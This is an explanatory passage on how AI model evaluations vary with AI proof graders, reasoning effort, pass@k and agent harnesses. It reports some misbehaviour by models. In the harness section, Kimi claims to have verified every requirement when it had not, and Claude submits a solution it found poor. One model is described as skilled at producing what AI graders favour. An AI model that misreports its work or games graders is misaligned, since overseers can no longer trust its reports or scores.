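Relying on such verdicts is risky because they are based on a few tasks, rarely come with a full record of the prompts and can't easily be combined. Epoch AI noted that Grok 4 had a better reputation for citations than Deep Think, but called the contrast anecdotal because different mathematicians had asked different questions. Wrong answers can also be persuasive. Naskręcki found that Grok 4 could write convincing proofs that were false. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Scientific American that models sometimes make a crucial mistake deep inside a tedious calculation. An expert who tries a system for an afternoon may miss such errors, while First Proof's referees spent two days looking for them.

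Blinding protects against a grader's expectations, but a referee who sees only a finished proof can't judge what the system is like to work with. The two methods work best in sequence. Evaluators can use the systems informally to find out what to measure, such as how often a model abandons a task, and then measure it for every system in a blind test.

### Can AI graders settle the disputes?

Gonzalez and colleagues built QEDBench to test whether AI models can grade proofs as well as experts. If they can, researchers could test every system on hundreds of problems under one standard. The team took 272 problems from textbooks and graduate exams, reworded them and had five models write proofs. Forty-eight experts, each in their own field, spent more than 1,000 hours grading the proofs on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.9 as the pass mark. Seven AI models then graded the same proofs using rubrics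 that the experts had refined.

The table compares three of the AI graders with the experts, who passed 67.7% of the proofs. The last two columns follow from the published pass and error rates.

| AI grader | Proofs passed | Bad proofs passed | Agreement with experts | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | 82% | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 79% | 0.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | 74% | 0.28 |

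Llama's 74% agreement with the experts is much less impressive than it sounds, because a grader that passed every proof would agree with them 67.7% of the time and have a κ of zero. DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate is the closest to the experts', but GPT-5.2 Pro agrees with them more often about individual proofs. DeepSeek-V3's rate is close partly because its errors cancel out, as it passed some proofs that the experts had failed and failed 12.3% of those they had passed.

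Errors of this kind shrink the differences between systems. At GPT-5.2 Pro's error rates, a system with a true pass rate *p* would have a measured rate of about

0.38 + 0.53p

Systems that truly pass 80% and 60% would therefore score about 81% and 70%, which roughly halves the gap but keeps the order. The order would reverse if the weaker system wrote so persuasively that 70% of its bad proofs passed, because it would then score about 83%. This is a risk with GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz describes as very good at producing what an AI grader will regard highly.

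The graders' bias also varied by field. In combinatorics, Llama's marks were on average 0.36 higher than the experts', while in complex analysis Grok 4's were 0.15 lower. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that AI graders penalise steps in complex analysis that specialists accept as routine. When the researchers changed the rubric to tell GPT-5.2 Pro to penalise advanced theorems used without derivation, the correlation between its marks and the experts' fell only from 0.69 to 0.67. The experts hadn't graded by that rule, so the correlation should have fallen further if the model had followed it closely.

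Adding more AI graders may not help either. One abstract algebra proof was circular because it assumed what it was supposed to show, that a certain map leaves every rational number unchanged. The expert gave it 0.5, but all seven AI graders gave it full marks, so a majority vote would not have corrected the error.

These graders date from early 2026 or earlier, and newer models are probably better. A good AI grader could already help by flagging suspicious steps for a referee to check. But even with a perfect grader, somebody would have to decide how much clarity and credit should count.

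### What more data could settle

Two experts who disagree can find out why by exchanging their problems and full transcripts, then grading each other's cases without seeing the systems' names. If Ivanisvili and Romik had done this with 50 problems each, they would probably have agreed on how often Deep Think invents references. Repeating the early GPT-6.2 tests on the released version would show whether the last-minute changes fixed the loops.

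More data won't resolve a disagreement that arises because experts weight the criteria differently. In the invented example with Systems A and B, a thousand more proofs would make the marks more precise, but the first expert would still prefer A and the second B. Publishing separate marks for each criterion would be useful, because readers could then apply their own weights.

Some disputes involve both kinds of disagreement. If somebody proved the missing claim in ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 8, the referees would know that the solution's strategy works. They could still disagree about how much credit a system deserves when it relies on a true statement it neither proved nor cited correctly.

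## Reasoning effort and compute: variants made from the same weights

Experts who compare notes about one model may have run it at different effort levels, or one of them may have paid for a "Pro" mode. Companies can create such variants without training a new model, by letting the existing one reason for longer or by running it several times and combining the results. Both methods use more compute.

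### How the effort setting works

Open models show how the reasoning effort setting works. Ronacher (2026), in *What Is Reasoning*, explains that the setting for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models, is a line in the system prompt such as "Reasoning: low". OpenAI trained the models to respond to this line. A developer could do this, for example, by penalising long reasoning more heavily when the effort is set to "low". DwarfStar, a program that runs DeepSeek's models, adds a paragraph at the maximum setting that asks for an "absolute maximum with no shortcuts permitted". To turn reasoning off, it starts the model's response with the marker that normally ends the reasoning, so the model goes straight to its answer.

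Longer reasoning gives the model more computation, because each new token takes another pass through the weights. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* describes the effort level as controlling how much work Claude decides to do in each turn. At a higher level, the model has more chances to try an approach, find a mistake and start again.

Less is known about closed models. Ronacher thinks that OpenAI's closed models also receive their effort level as text, partly because users can get most of them to output how much "juice" they have. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for programmers, states only that the setting guides how much the model thinks, and that models use fewer tokens on easy tasks at any level. GPT-5.5 runs at medium effort by default, so a tester who keeps the default hasn't tried the model at its strongest.

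A tester who raises the effort level may also need to raise the limit on output tokens. OpenAI counts hidden reasoning towards this limit, and a model that reaches it while reasoning returns no visible answer, though the customer still pays for the tokens. Higher effort could therefore easily lower a score when the limit is tight. OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first.

Variants made from the same weights can differ in their safeguards as well as their reasoning effort. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Such safeguards can affect a score. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the earlier Fable 5.1, Anthropic's servers sent flagged requests to older Opus models. Those models produced about 4% of the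 output tokens, so the published score doesn't measure Fable 5.1 alone.

### Parallel attempts and "Pro" modes

A model that starts with a bad approach may spend all its reasoning on it. Running the model several times on the same question makes it more likely that at least one attempt starts well. To turn the attempts into one answer, the system can take the most common answer, have a model compare the attempts and choose or merge them, or run a program that checks each one.

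Companies disclose little about how their most expensive modes work. In 2025, OpenAI and Google said that GPT-5 Pro and Deep Think work in parallel, as Grok 4 Heavy does, but they didn't say how many attempts each makes or how it combines them. OpenAI's guide presents GPT-5.5 Pro as the option for harder problems when users can wait longer for an answer, but doesn't describe its method.

Pro is a separate setting from effort level. SemiAnalysis' *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* reports that OpenAI's standard and Pro models each offer the same five effort levels, from no reasoning to xhigh, so a result reported only as "Pro" is incomplete. It is a reasonable guess that a Pro mode uses the same weights as the standard model, but a company could also train those weights further for Pro mode.

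### Pass@k

The benefit of repeated attempts is usually measured by pass@k, the share of problems that a system solves at least once in *k* attempts. A tester could make exactly *k* attempts at each problem, but the result would depend heavily on luck. It is better to make a larger number of attempts, *n*, and count the correct ones, *c*. The estimate for one problem is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

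C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* wrong ones. The fraction is the probability that *k* randomly chosen attempts are all wrong. The benchmark's score is the average over all its problems.

Suppose a model solves a problem in 2 of 10 attempts, and the tester wants pass@3. There are 120 ways to choose three attempts, and 56 of them contain only wrong answers:

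pass@3 = 1 − 56/120 = 53%

The formula above is right on average. A simpler method treats the measured 20% as the true success rate and calculates 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, but its results are too low on average.

### Repeated runs on FrontierMath

In October 2025 Epoch AI ran GPT-5 at medium effort 32 times on the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 of FrontierMath. It also had 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that could search the web. The table shows the share of problems solved at least once.

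| Attempts | GPT-5 | ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 27% |
| 2 | 35% | 34% |
| 4 | 39% | 40% |
| 8 | 43% | 45% |
| 16 | 45% | 49% |
| 32 | 46% | – |

GPT-5 mostly solved the same problems each time. On average, it solved 85 problems in one run and 101 in two, so it solved about 69 of the 85 (81%) again in the second run. If it had a 29% chance on every problem, it would solve 50% of them in two attempts and practically all in 32.

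Each doubling of the number of attempts also added less than the one before. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 would level off below 50%. As a check, Epoch AI had GPT-5 try ten problems that no run had solved another 100 times each, and it solved none of them. This makes it unlikely that many of the unsolved problems were nearly within reach, but GPT-5 could still have a very small chance of solving some. In Epoch AI's example, a model that gets each of a problem's ten steps right half the time would need about 709 attempts for an even chance of solving it.

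Adding every other system's runs raised the total only to the 57% mentioned earlier. GPT-5's 32 runs contributed only one problem that nothing else had solved, while ChatGPT Agent contributed 14, probably because of its web search. All these figures predate the corrections to FrontierMath.

Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a later experiment in which GPT-5.4 at xhigh effort had a pass@10 of 38% (18 of 48 problems) on the first version of Tier 4. GPT-5.4 Pro got the same score while submitting only one answer per problem.

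We would expect this result if Pro made about ten attempts and nearly always recognised the right one, but it doesn't show that Pro works this way. Pro may reason for longer in each attempt, or combine partial ideas from several. The two sets of 18 solved problems also differed. One of the ten standard runs solved a problem that no model had solved before, so Pro must have missed it and solved at least one that the ten runs missed.

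### When repeated attempts are useful

Pass@k gives a system credit for a correct answer even if nobody could have picked it out from the wrong ones without the benchmark's answer key. A user with a new problem has no answer key, so ten attempts are much more useful to a programmer with a good test suite, or a mathematician whose proofs Lean can check, than to someone who gets ten plausible essays.

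Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and various other wrong answers otherwise. Its pass@10 is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. A user who can check answers needs 3.3 attempts on average to get the right one. Without a way to check, a user might take the most common answer, which is right 30% of the time with a single attempt but almost always wrong with enough attempts.

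Guessing also inflates pass@k when there are few possible answers. Random guessing gives a pass@5 of 97% on a yes-or-no question. FrontierMath mostly avoids this because its answers are hard to guess.

### The o3 and o3-mini scores

The best-known dispute over computing and scores also concerned FrontierMath. In December 2024 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, announced that its new model o3 could solve over 25% of the problems "in aggressive test-time compute settings", as quoted in BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. No other available model had reached 2% at the time. Test-time compute is the computing a model uses to answer, rather than the computing used to train it. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and on 18 April Epoch AI published its own result, about 10%. The gap was larger for the smaller o3-mini, for which OpenAI reported 32% at high effort with a Python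 tool and Epoch AI measured 11%.

Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness, more compute, or different problems (OpenAI's set had 180 and Epoch AI's had 290). The choice of problems probably can't explain the o3-mini gap by itself. OpenAI's score of 32% on 180 problems is about 58 correct answers. If the larger set included those 58 problems, solving only those would have given o3-mini a score of 20%. Chance can't explain the gap either, because the standard error of Epoch AI's score is only 1.8 points.

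The weights of the released o3 may also have differed from those of the pre-release version. *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* (Gülen, 2025) reports OpenAI's explanation that the released o3 was "tuned for speed". ARC Prize, which had tested a pre-release version, also found that the public o3 was a different model.

The best evidence about o3-mini comes from Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, who had the model's reasoning from the high-scoring run. In a comment on the post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, he describes the reasoning as extremely long and the model as fairly good at catching its own errors. This supports the explanation that o3-mini scored higher because it had much more compute. Glazer also points out that OpenAI's announcements of o3 and o3-mini each contained two scores, one of 10% or less and one of at least 25%. Epoch AI's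 results are close to the lower scores.

It is unclear how much computing OpenAI used, what its harness did and whether it took a majority vote over several attempts. Glazer was fairly sure that the public couldn't get the higher performance. The announcement misled even experts about what they would be able to use. Glazer had expected o3 to win an easy gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but the post's author knew of no recent Olympiad problem that the public o3-mini could solve. The author attributes this mainly to the kind of problem, since FrontierMath problems require final answers and Olympiad problems require proofs.

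### Equal effort, tokens, cost or time

Testers can now publish a score for each model at every effort level. Claude Fable 5.1 scored from 58 to 66 across its five levels on the version of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index in use in September 2026. The lowest level used 13.1 million output tokens for the whole index and the highest used 143.7 million, or 11 times as many. On average, the score rose about 2.3 points each time the number of output tokens doubled. The last step, from xhigh to max, added one point and raised the cost per task from $2.72 to $3.76.

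Two models run at the same effort label can use different amounts of compute. At max effort, Fable 5.1 scored four points higher than Fable 5 but used about 1.7 times as many output tokens, so some of its lead might have come from the extra tokens. Comparing across effort levels helps settle this, because Fable 5.1 at xhigh still scored three points higher than Fable 5 at max, and cost $2.72 per task instead of $3.14. The lower cost was partly due to Anthropic cutting the price of rereading stored input by 75%.

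Models can also rank differently when compared at equal cost rather than at equal token counts. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol the same score, 61, on the Intelligence Index. Astra used fewer tokens, but each token cost 2.5 times as much, so Sol was cheaper for the same result. On a separate index of coding agents, Astra used a third as many tokens as Sol, which offset its higher price per token, and it scored two points higher at about the same cost.

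The same programming test results can be used to rank coding agents in several ways. A leaderboard published by Kotlin (2026), the programming language project, compares agents on success, cost and speed. The six setups below all ran at the "high" effort level. The last three columns show averages per task.

| Setup | Tasks solved | Cost | Tokens (millions) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 5.5 | 75.3% | $0.84 | 1.42 | 9.2 |
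| Claude Code, Fable 5.1 | 73.7% | $2.64 | 1.84 | 11.4 |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 70.7% | $3.13 | 1.77 | 6.2 |
| Codex, GPT-6.1 Sol | 70.0% | $0.55 | 2.21 | 6.2 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 5.5 | 68.0% | $0.22 | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 67.7% | $0.08 | 5.01 | 9.2 |

Opus 5.5 ranks first when setups are matched only by effort label. GPT-6 Astra ranks first among setups that average less than seven minutes, and GPT-6.1 Sol ranks first among those that cost less than $0.60. Sonnet 5.5 is the only one that uses fewer than a million tokens. DeepSeek's model uses the most tokens but costs the least. These figures are averages, so a hard limit of seven minutes would cut off some of Astra's longer tasks and lower its score. The harnesses also differ, so the table ranks combinations of model and harness.

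By November, Fable 5.2 led the Intelligence Index with 65 at max effort. It averaged 44.1 minutes and $26.54 per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, while the median time for comparable models was 12.9 minutes. The $26.54 can't be compared with Fable 5.1's $3.76, because Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced or revised many of the index's tests on 27 October.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three points below Fable 5.2, but OpenAI led at most budgets. Its models made up most of Artificial Analysis's Pareto frontier, the set of configurations that no other configuration beats on both score and cost. Anthropic's and Meta's models made up the rest. GPT-6.2 Sol, for example, matched the older GPT-6 Astra's score of 57 at about 15% of the cost per task.

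Even for a single model, a fast mode can reduce time while raising cost. Fable 5.2's fast mode generates tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly at twice the price. This would cut the average task from 44 minutes to about 18 at best, and raise its cost to about $53. Fable 5.2 would then rank higher when models are compared at equal time, but lower at equal cost.

A company can also change how much its models reason from one version to the next. micjm's *OpenAI may be in cost control mode* (2026), a blog post based on a leaderboard where AI agents compete on the same tasks, found that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol reasoned far less than their opponents, while their predecessors, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, had been about average. micjm concludes that OpenAI tuned the new models to save money. OpenAI presents the same change as an improvement, with better results from fewer output tokens. Astra's five-point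 gain on the Intelligence Index supports OpenAI's account, but its lack of progress on the coding index fits micjm's. Neither result shows how the GPT-6.2 models would perform if they reasoned as much as their predecessors.

### Where more effort hurts

On some tasks, more effort lowers the score. FrontierCode, a benchmark from the company Cognition, tests whether a software project's maintainers would accept a model's changes. *Claude Fable 5.2* (Aleinikov, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% at xhigh effort, for $14.19 per task, and 45.7% at max effort, for $44.70 per task.

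A difference of 3.4 points could be partly luck, but other Claude models show a similar pattern. LLM Reference's *FrontierCode Main* lists the best effort level for each model on an earlier version of the test, which had 100 tasks and scores averaged over five runs. Claude Opus 5.5 and Opus 5 both did best at medium effort, while GPT-6 Astra did best at max. A comparison at max effort would therefore have favoured Astra.

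The grading may be part of the reason. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* lists "scope discipline" among its criteria, along with correctness and style. A model that works longer has more opportunities to change code it wasn't asked to change, and a maintainer may reject a correct repair that comes with unwanted additions. A mathematics test that checks only the final answer has no such penalty.

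OpenAI recommends xhigh effort only when a customer's own tests show a clear benefit, and Aleinikov advises starting with Fable at high. At the FrontierCode prices, three attempts at xhigh cost $42.57, slightly less than one at max, so a programmer who can tell good code from bad could run three at xhigh instead and keep the best.

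## The harness: how the software around a model changes its score

Raising reasoning effort helps far more in some harnesses than in others. When ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 in its standard harness, the score rose from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at max. In a second harness, adapted to OpenAI's models, the same model's score rose only from 98.0% to 98.6%. At low effort, the harness alone made a difference of about 80 points.

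A harness can matter this much because an agent may call its model hundreds of times during one task, and the harness handles everything between the calls.

### The agent loop, step by step

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides a harness's work into six parts: observations, context, control of the loop, actions, stored progress, and checks. In the loop, the model calls tools and receives their results until either the model or the harness ends it.

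Any of these steps can make the model fail a task it could otherwise have completed. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran five models in each of four harnesses (OpenHands, DeepSeek Harness, PI and openJiuwen) on 282 tasks, then read many of the records to find out why the results differed.

Codex and Claude Code give the model long instructions, including advice to keep a to-do list. People mostly use both products interactively, but METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do on their own, ran them with no user present. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering to do more if the user wished. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

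A model's tool calls must have the form the harness expects. Kimi K3 often called the editing tool in OpenHands without the text to insert. OpenHands ends a run after several identical failures, and it ended 48 of Kimi's runs for this reason. On one task, Kimi had completed its design but sent the same faulty edit four times, and OpenHands stopped the run before Kimi had written any code. The same design passed in PI and openJiuwen.

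Next, the harness runs the command and returns the result. On a task that involved moving text within an image, Kimi made the same mistake in two harnesses. It started the image editor GIMP without the instruction that closes it, so GIMP waited for more input. PI has no default time limit on commands, so the model never received a result and the run ended at the 40-minute deadline. openJiuwen stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. Kimi then worked out what was missing, found that GIMP had luckily already saved the image, and finished in 11 minutes. GPT-6 Astra depends less on the harness's time limit, because it set its own on more than half of its commands in PI.

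As results accumulate, the harness has to shorten the history. In July 2026 ARC Prize's harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out each game again at every move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of dropping them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens.

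Shortening the history can also lower a model's score. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on ProgramBench, where a model has to rebuild a whole program. Adding context compression to a simple harness cut Qwen3.7-Max's input tokens by 54% but lowered its score by 4.9 points. Hu and colleagues think the shortened history lost requirements and debugging information that the model needed later.

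Harnesses also differ in what they do after an interruption. If a model reaches its output limit in the middle of a turn, PI ends the run, while openJiuwen asks the model to continue from its partial reasoning. openJiuwen resumed 100 runs this way, and 48 of them scored above zero.

Finally, either the model or the harness must decide when the work is finished, and a model's own report is poor evidence of that. In openJiuwen, Kimi failed 45 of the 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. It wrote a final report in 35 of these failures, each time claiming to have verified every requirement. One task was to design a games-console chip whose picture matched a reference exactly. Kimi compared frame 60 of its simulation with frame 40 of the chip's output, found no differences and reported success, although 123 of the 61,440 pixels were wrong. openJiuwen prompted it to check again, but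 Kimi spent seven more turns on the same faulty comparison.

A harness can run its own checks instead of relying on the model's. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a harness for small models that does not accept a task as complete until checks on the output files pass. Switching off five of its six interventions at this stage lowered the score by 0.152 on a 0-to-1 scale (95% confidence interval 0.064 to 0.246).

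Harnesses rarely make repairs themselves. In ten pairs of runs that Li and colleagues examined closely, the model started 180 of the 192 responses to a failure. The harness mattered mainly because it determined whether the model received information about the failure and had a chance to respond.

### Splitting a score into parts

Statisticians describe results like these by splitting each score into five parts:

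score = overall mean + model effect + harness effect + interaction + noise

In this invented example, two models take the same test in two harnesses:

| | Harness X | Harness Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 54 | 58 | 56 |
| Model B | 40 | 64 | 52 |
| Average | 47 | 61 | 54 |

The overall mean is 54. Model A averages 2 points above it and Model B 2 points below, so the model effects are +2 and −2. The harness effects are −7 for X and +7 for Y. Adding the model and harness effects to the mean gives a predicted score of 54 + 2 − 7 = 49 for Model A in Harness X, but its actual score is 54. If there is no noise, the extra 5 points are the interaction. The same calculation gives +5 or −5 for each of the other scores.

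Model A leads by 14 points in Harness X and trails by 6 in Harness Y:

14 = 4 + 10

−6 = 4 − 10

The 4 is the difference between the model effects, and the 10 comes from the interaction. The ranking flips because the 10 is larger. A harness effect of any size can't flip a ranking, because it raises or lowers both models' scores equally.

Two of the models that Li and colleagues tested on Terminal-Bench 4 show a real case:

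| | OpenHands | PI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2% | 60.3% |

Here the model effects are 5.6 points in each direction, the harness effects are 4.0 and the interaction is 9.5. GPT-6 Astra also led in the other two harnesses.

Each model had only one counted run on each of the 63 tasks, so the scores are noisy. Claude's 7.9-point lead in OpenHands has a standard error of about 9 points if the two scores are independent, so Claude may not really be ahead there. But the gap between the models changes by 38.1 points from one harness to the other, with a standard error of about 12. Even allowing for this being the most extreme pair of harnesses in the study, the size of GPT-6 Astra's lead almost certainly depends on the harness, though it is less certain that the ranking reverses.

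### Studies that found large differences

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that for long tasks and similarly strong models, the harness often matters more than the model. One of its main examples is SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repairs, on which Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% in the standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. That 9.5-point difference is larger than the 4.9-point range among the six leading models in the standard harness.

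These figures come from a leaderboard run by the company Morph. If both runs used all 731 problems, the 9.5-point difference is probably not due to chance. Comparing it with the 4.9 points is of limited use, because the six models at the top of a ranking are bound to be close together. On the older SWE-bench Verified, the harness and the model mattered about equally. Hu and colleagues found that the best and worst harnesses for one model were 19.4 points apart, while Claude models in one harness were up to 22.8 points apart.

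The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs the same models in more than one harness, found even larger differences on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-Agent, a harness for software repairs, and 34% in a general-purpose one. GPT-5 at medium effort scored 46% and 12%. Both models scored 34 points lower in the general-purpose harness, so Claude led by 22 points in each.

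Starace compared five models in three harnesses on GAIA, a test of questions that require web searches and other tools. The study's design was unusually strong because, according to Wang and Huang, Starace pre-registered the comparison, fixing the plan before seeing the results. The same model's score differed by up to 28 points between harnesses. Pre-registration prevents a researcher from choosing the most dramatic test afterwards, though 28 points is still the largest of many differences.

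*PolyWorkBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in four harnesses on 67 multilingual office tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.923 in Claude Code, the highest score overall, but only 0.698 in Codex, where it ranked sixth. GLM-5.1 scored between 0.781 and 0.790 across the four harnesses. GLM-5.2, a newer model from the same family, did best in Codex, so Codex isn't simply a bad harness for these tasks.

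These scores are from each model's best of three complete runs, although they are labeled "Pass@1" in the table. If we instead take the best of the three results for each task, Claude's gap between the two harnesses falls from 22.5 to 14.1 points, so some of its failures in Codex were intermittent. The older Claude Opus 4.7 also scored 18.5 points lower in Codex than in Claude Code, which makes it less likely that the gap is due to chance.

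Zhang and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs for each combination. The minimal harness never retried a failed tool call or shortened the history. The improved one did both, and the full one added self-checks and the ability to return to an earlier state.

| | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
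| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Zhang and colleagues report that the variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models. That ratio partly reflects their choice of three models with nearly equal scores on a public leaderboard and one harness that lacked most useful features. It could have been very different with other models and harnesses.

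They also count six ranking reversals among nine comparisons, but three of these depend on a gap of half a point, or one success in 200 attempts. The harness effects alone account for about 88% of the variance among the nine scores. The better harnesses helped all three models, but the evidence that they changed the models' ranking is weak.

The harness can matter even more for small models. Wang and Huang tested a two-billion-parameter model, which scored 0.821 in the harness they designed and 0.271 in the best of three others. In the other harnesses, the model often stopped without finishing the task, and 53 of 54 runs ended within two minutes despite a time limit of at least 90 minutes. Wang and Huang also designed the tasks, so an independent test might find a smaller gap.

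### ARC-AGI-3 under two setups

ARC-AGI-3 offers the clearest comparison because the same organisation ran the same model in both harnesses. In the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The adapted harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarises long conversations. At max effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000, and 98.6% in the adapted one, at about $17,000. The best-known scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are not a like-for-like comparison because the 99.9% came from a different effort level.

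In the standard harness, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 81.2%, according to Faisal's figures. ARC Prize's results table lists Astra at 100% and Fable at 97.72%. The table doesn't name the harness, but Astra's score comes from an adapted one, and Fable's presumably does too, since it is so far above 81.2%. If so, the ranking reverses with adapted harnesses, although a 2.3-point lead this close to 100% means little.

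The same table can also make progress look larger than it was. It shows GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September, a rise of 92 points. But the July score comes from the standard harness, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, a rise of about 55 points.

### Studies that found small differences

METR compared its own simple harnesses with commercial ones because it expected criticism for not using the commercial ones. It measured each model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes about half the time. Of METR's two harnesses, ReAct alternates between an action and its result, while Triframe has the model propose several actions and rate them before each step.

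METR resampled its tasks many times and recalculated the time horizons. For Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. For GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and METR's earlier trials with other models hadn't shown major improvements either.

These results count against the idea that a popular commercial harness always gets much more out of a model, but they don't prove that the harnesses are equal. METR thinks that small changes, such as a prompt not to give up early, could moderately improve the commercial harnesses. A version of GPT-5 trained for Codex might also do better in Codex, though METR doubts that it would more than double the time horizon.

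In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 tasks. For each model, pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses, and only the largest gap was clearly different from zero. Tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Each harness also had typical failures, which were the same for both models. For example, runs in OpenCode often got stuck in idle loops until time ran out.

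Fifty tasks are too few to rule out important differences in pass rates. If two harnesses produce different outcomes on 20% of the tasks, a test of this size can reliably detect only a gap of about 16 points or more. The difference in tokens is much too large to dismiss, and other results show the same pattern. On Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra scored 60.3% in PI for $4.66 per task and 52.4% in DeepSeek Harness for $19.94, more than four times as much.

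Hu and colleagues tested ten Qwen and DeepSeek models with both a minimal harness, mini-SWE-agent, and a full product, OpenCode. On 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's advantage fell from 6.0 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. The strongest DeepSeek model gained only 0.6 points from OpenCode. The Qwen trend could be partly noise, since 2.7 points is eight tasks, but the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard shows a similar decline. There, OpenHands beat the minimal harness by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 5.5 with the newer Claude 4 Sonnet.

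On less familiar, more open-ended tasks, by contrast, stronger models gained more than weaker ones. On the full ProgramBench, OpenCode raised the strongest Qwen model's score from 42.9% to 51.7% and the strongest DeepSeek model's from 45.1% to 52.5%. On a sample of 70 of these tasks, weaker models gained less from it or nothing. Hu and colleagues conclude that a complex harness makes up for a weak model's shortcomings on routine repairs, but that only a strong model can take advantage of it on a large project.

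### Why the studies disagree

Much of the conflict arises because the studies compared different kinds of harness. METR's simple harnesses already provide the most important feature, which is letting the model see the results of its actions and respond to them, so adding more features may achieve little. By contrast, ARC Prize's July harness deleted the model's reasoning, and Zhang and colleagues deliberately left useful features out of their minimal harness. Repairing a serious defect can easily raise a score by 10 points or more, but two good harnesses won't necessarily differ by as much.

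The effect of a harness also depends on the kind of task. A typical repair affects a few files, and companies may have trained their models on many similar problems. Rebuilding a program requires the model to investigate how the original behaves, and a harness can organise that investigation. Hu and colleagues tested subagents (separate calls to the model with their own instructions) on ProgramBench. Subagents designed for rebuilding programs raised scores by 5.9 and 4.5 points, while subagents with general software roles lowered them.

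Tight budgets favour efficient harnesses. Zhang and colleagues allowed 50 steps per task, and in the minimal harness, models often found a plausible repair but ran out of steps. A larger budget might have reduced the gap. To check whether its own limits explained the lack of a difference, METR raised the budget for Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

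A faulty connection between a model and a harness can be mistaken for a poor match between them. METR read the transcripts of tasks on which the commercial harnesses did much worse, found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers over extra spaces or line breaks, and rescored those runs. In Li, Zhou and colleagues' study, broken data streams from the model's provider cut off 25 of Kimi's 62 runs in PI on Terminal-Bench 4, which were counted as failures. Kimi's score of 11.1% in PI, against 28.6% in openJiuwen, therefore partly reflects how the harnesses handled a bad connection. Similar faults could have contributed to Claude's low scores in Codex on PolyWorkBench.

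Training may also contribute, as OpenAI's objection to generic harnesses implies. Li, Zhou and colleagues cite a study in which further training raised one Qwen model's score by 22.6 points in Codex but by 0.6 in Qwen Code, the harness made by the model's own developer. The model probably had little left to learn about Qwen Code.

In Li, Zhou and colleagues' tests, a company's own harness was not always the best one for its models, though it should be if training on one harness were the main explanation. Claude Code was the best harness for Claude Opus 5 on two of the three test sets, but OpenHands beat it by 7.9 points on Terminal-Bench 4. Codex was never the best harness for GPT-6 Astra, since PI or openJiuwen beat it on every test set by 2.2 to 4.8 points. These gaps are small enough to be luck, but they give no sign that a company's own harness has a large advantage.

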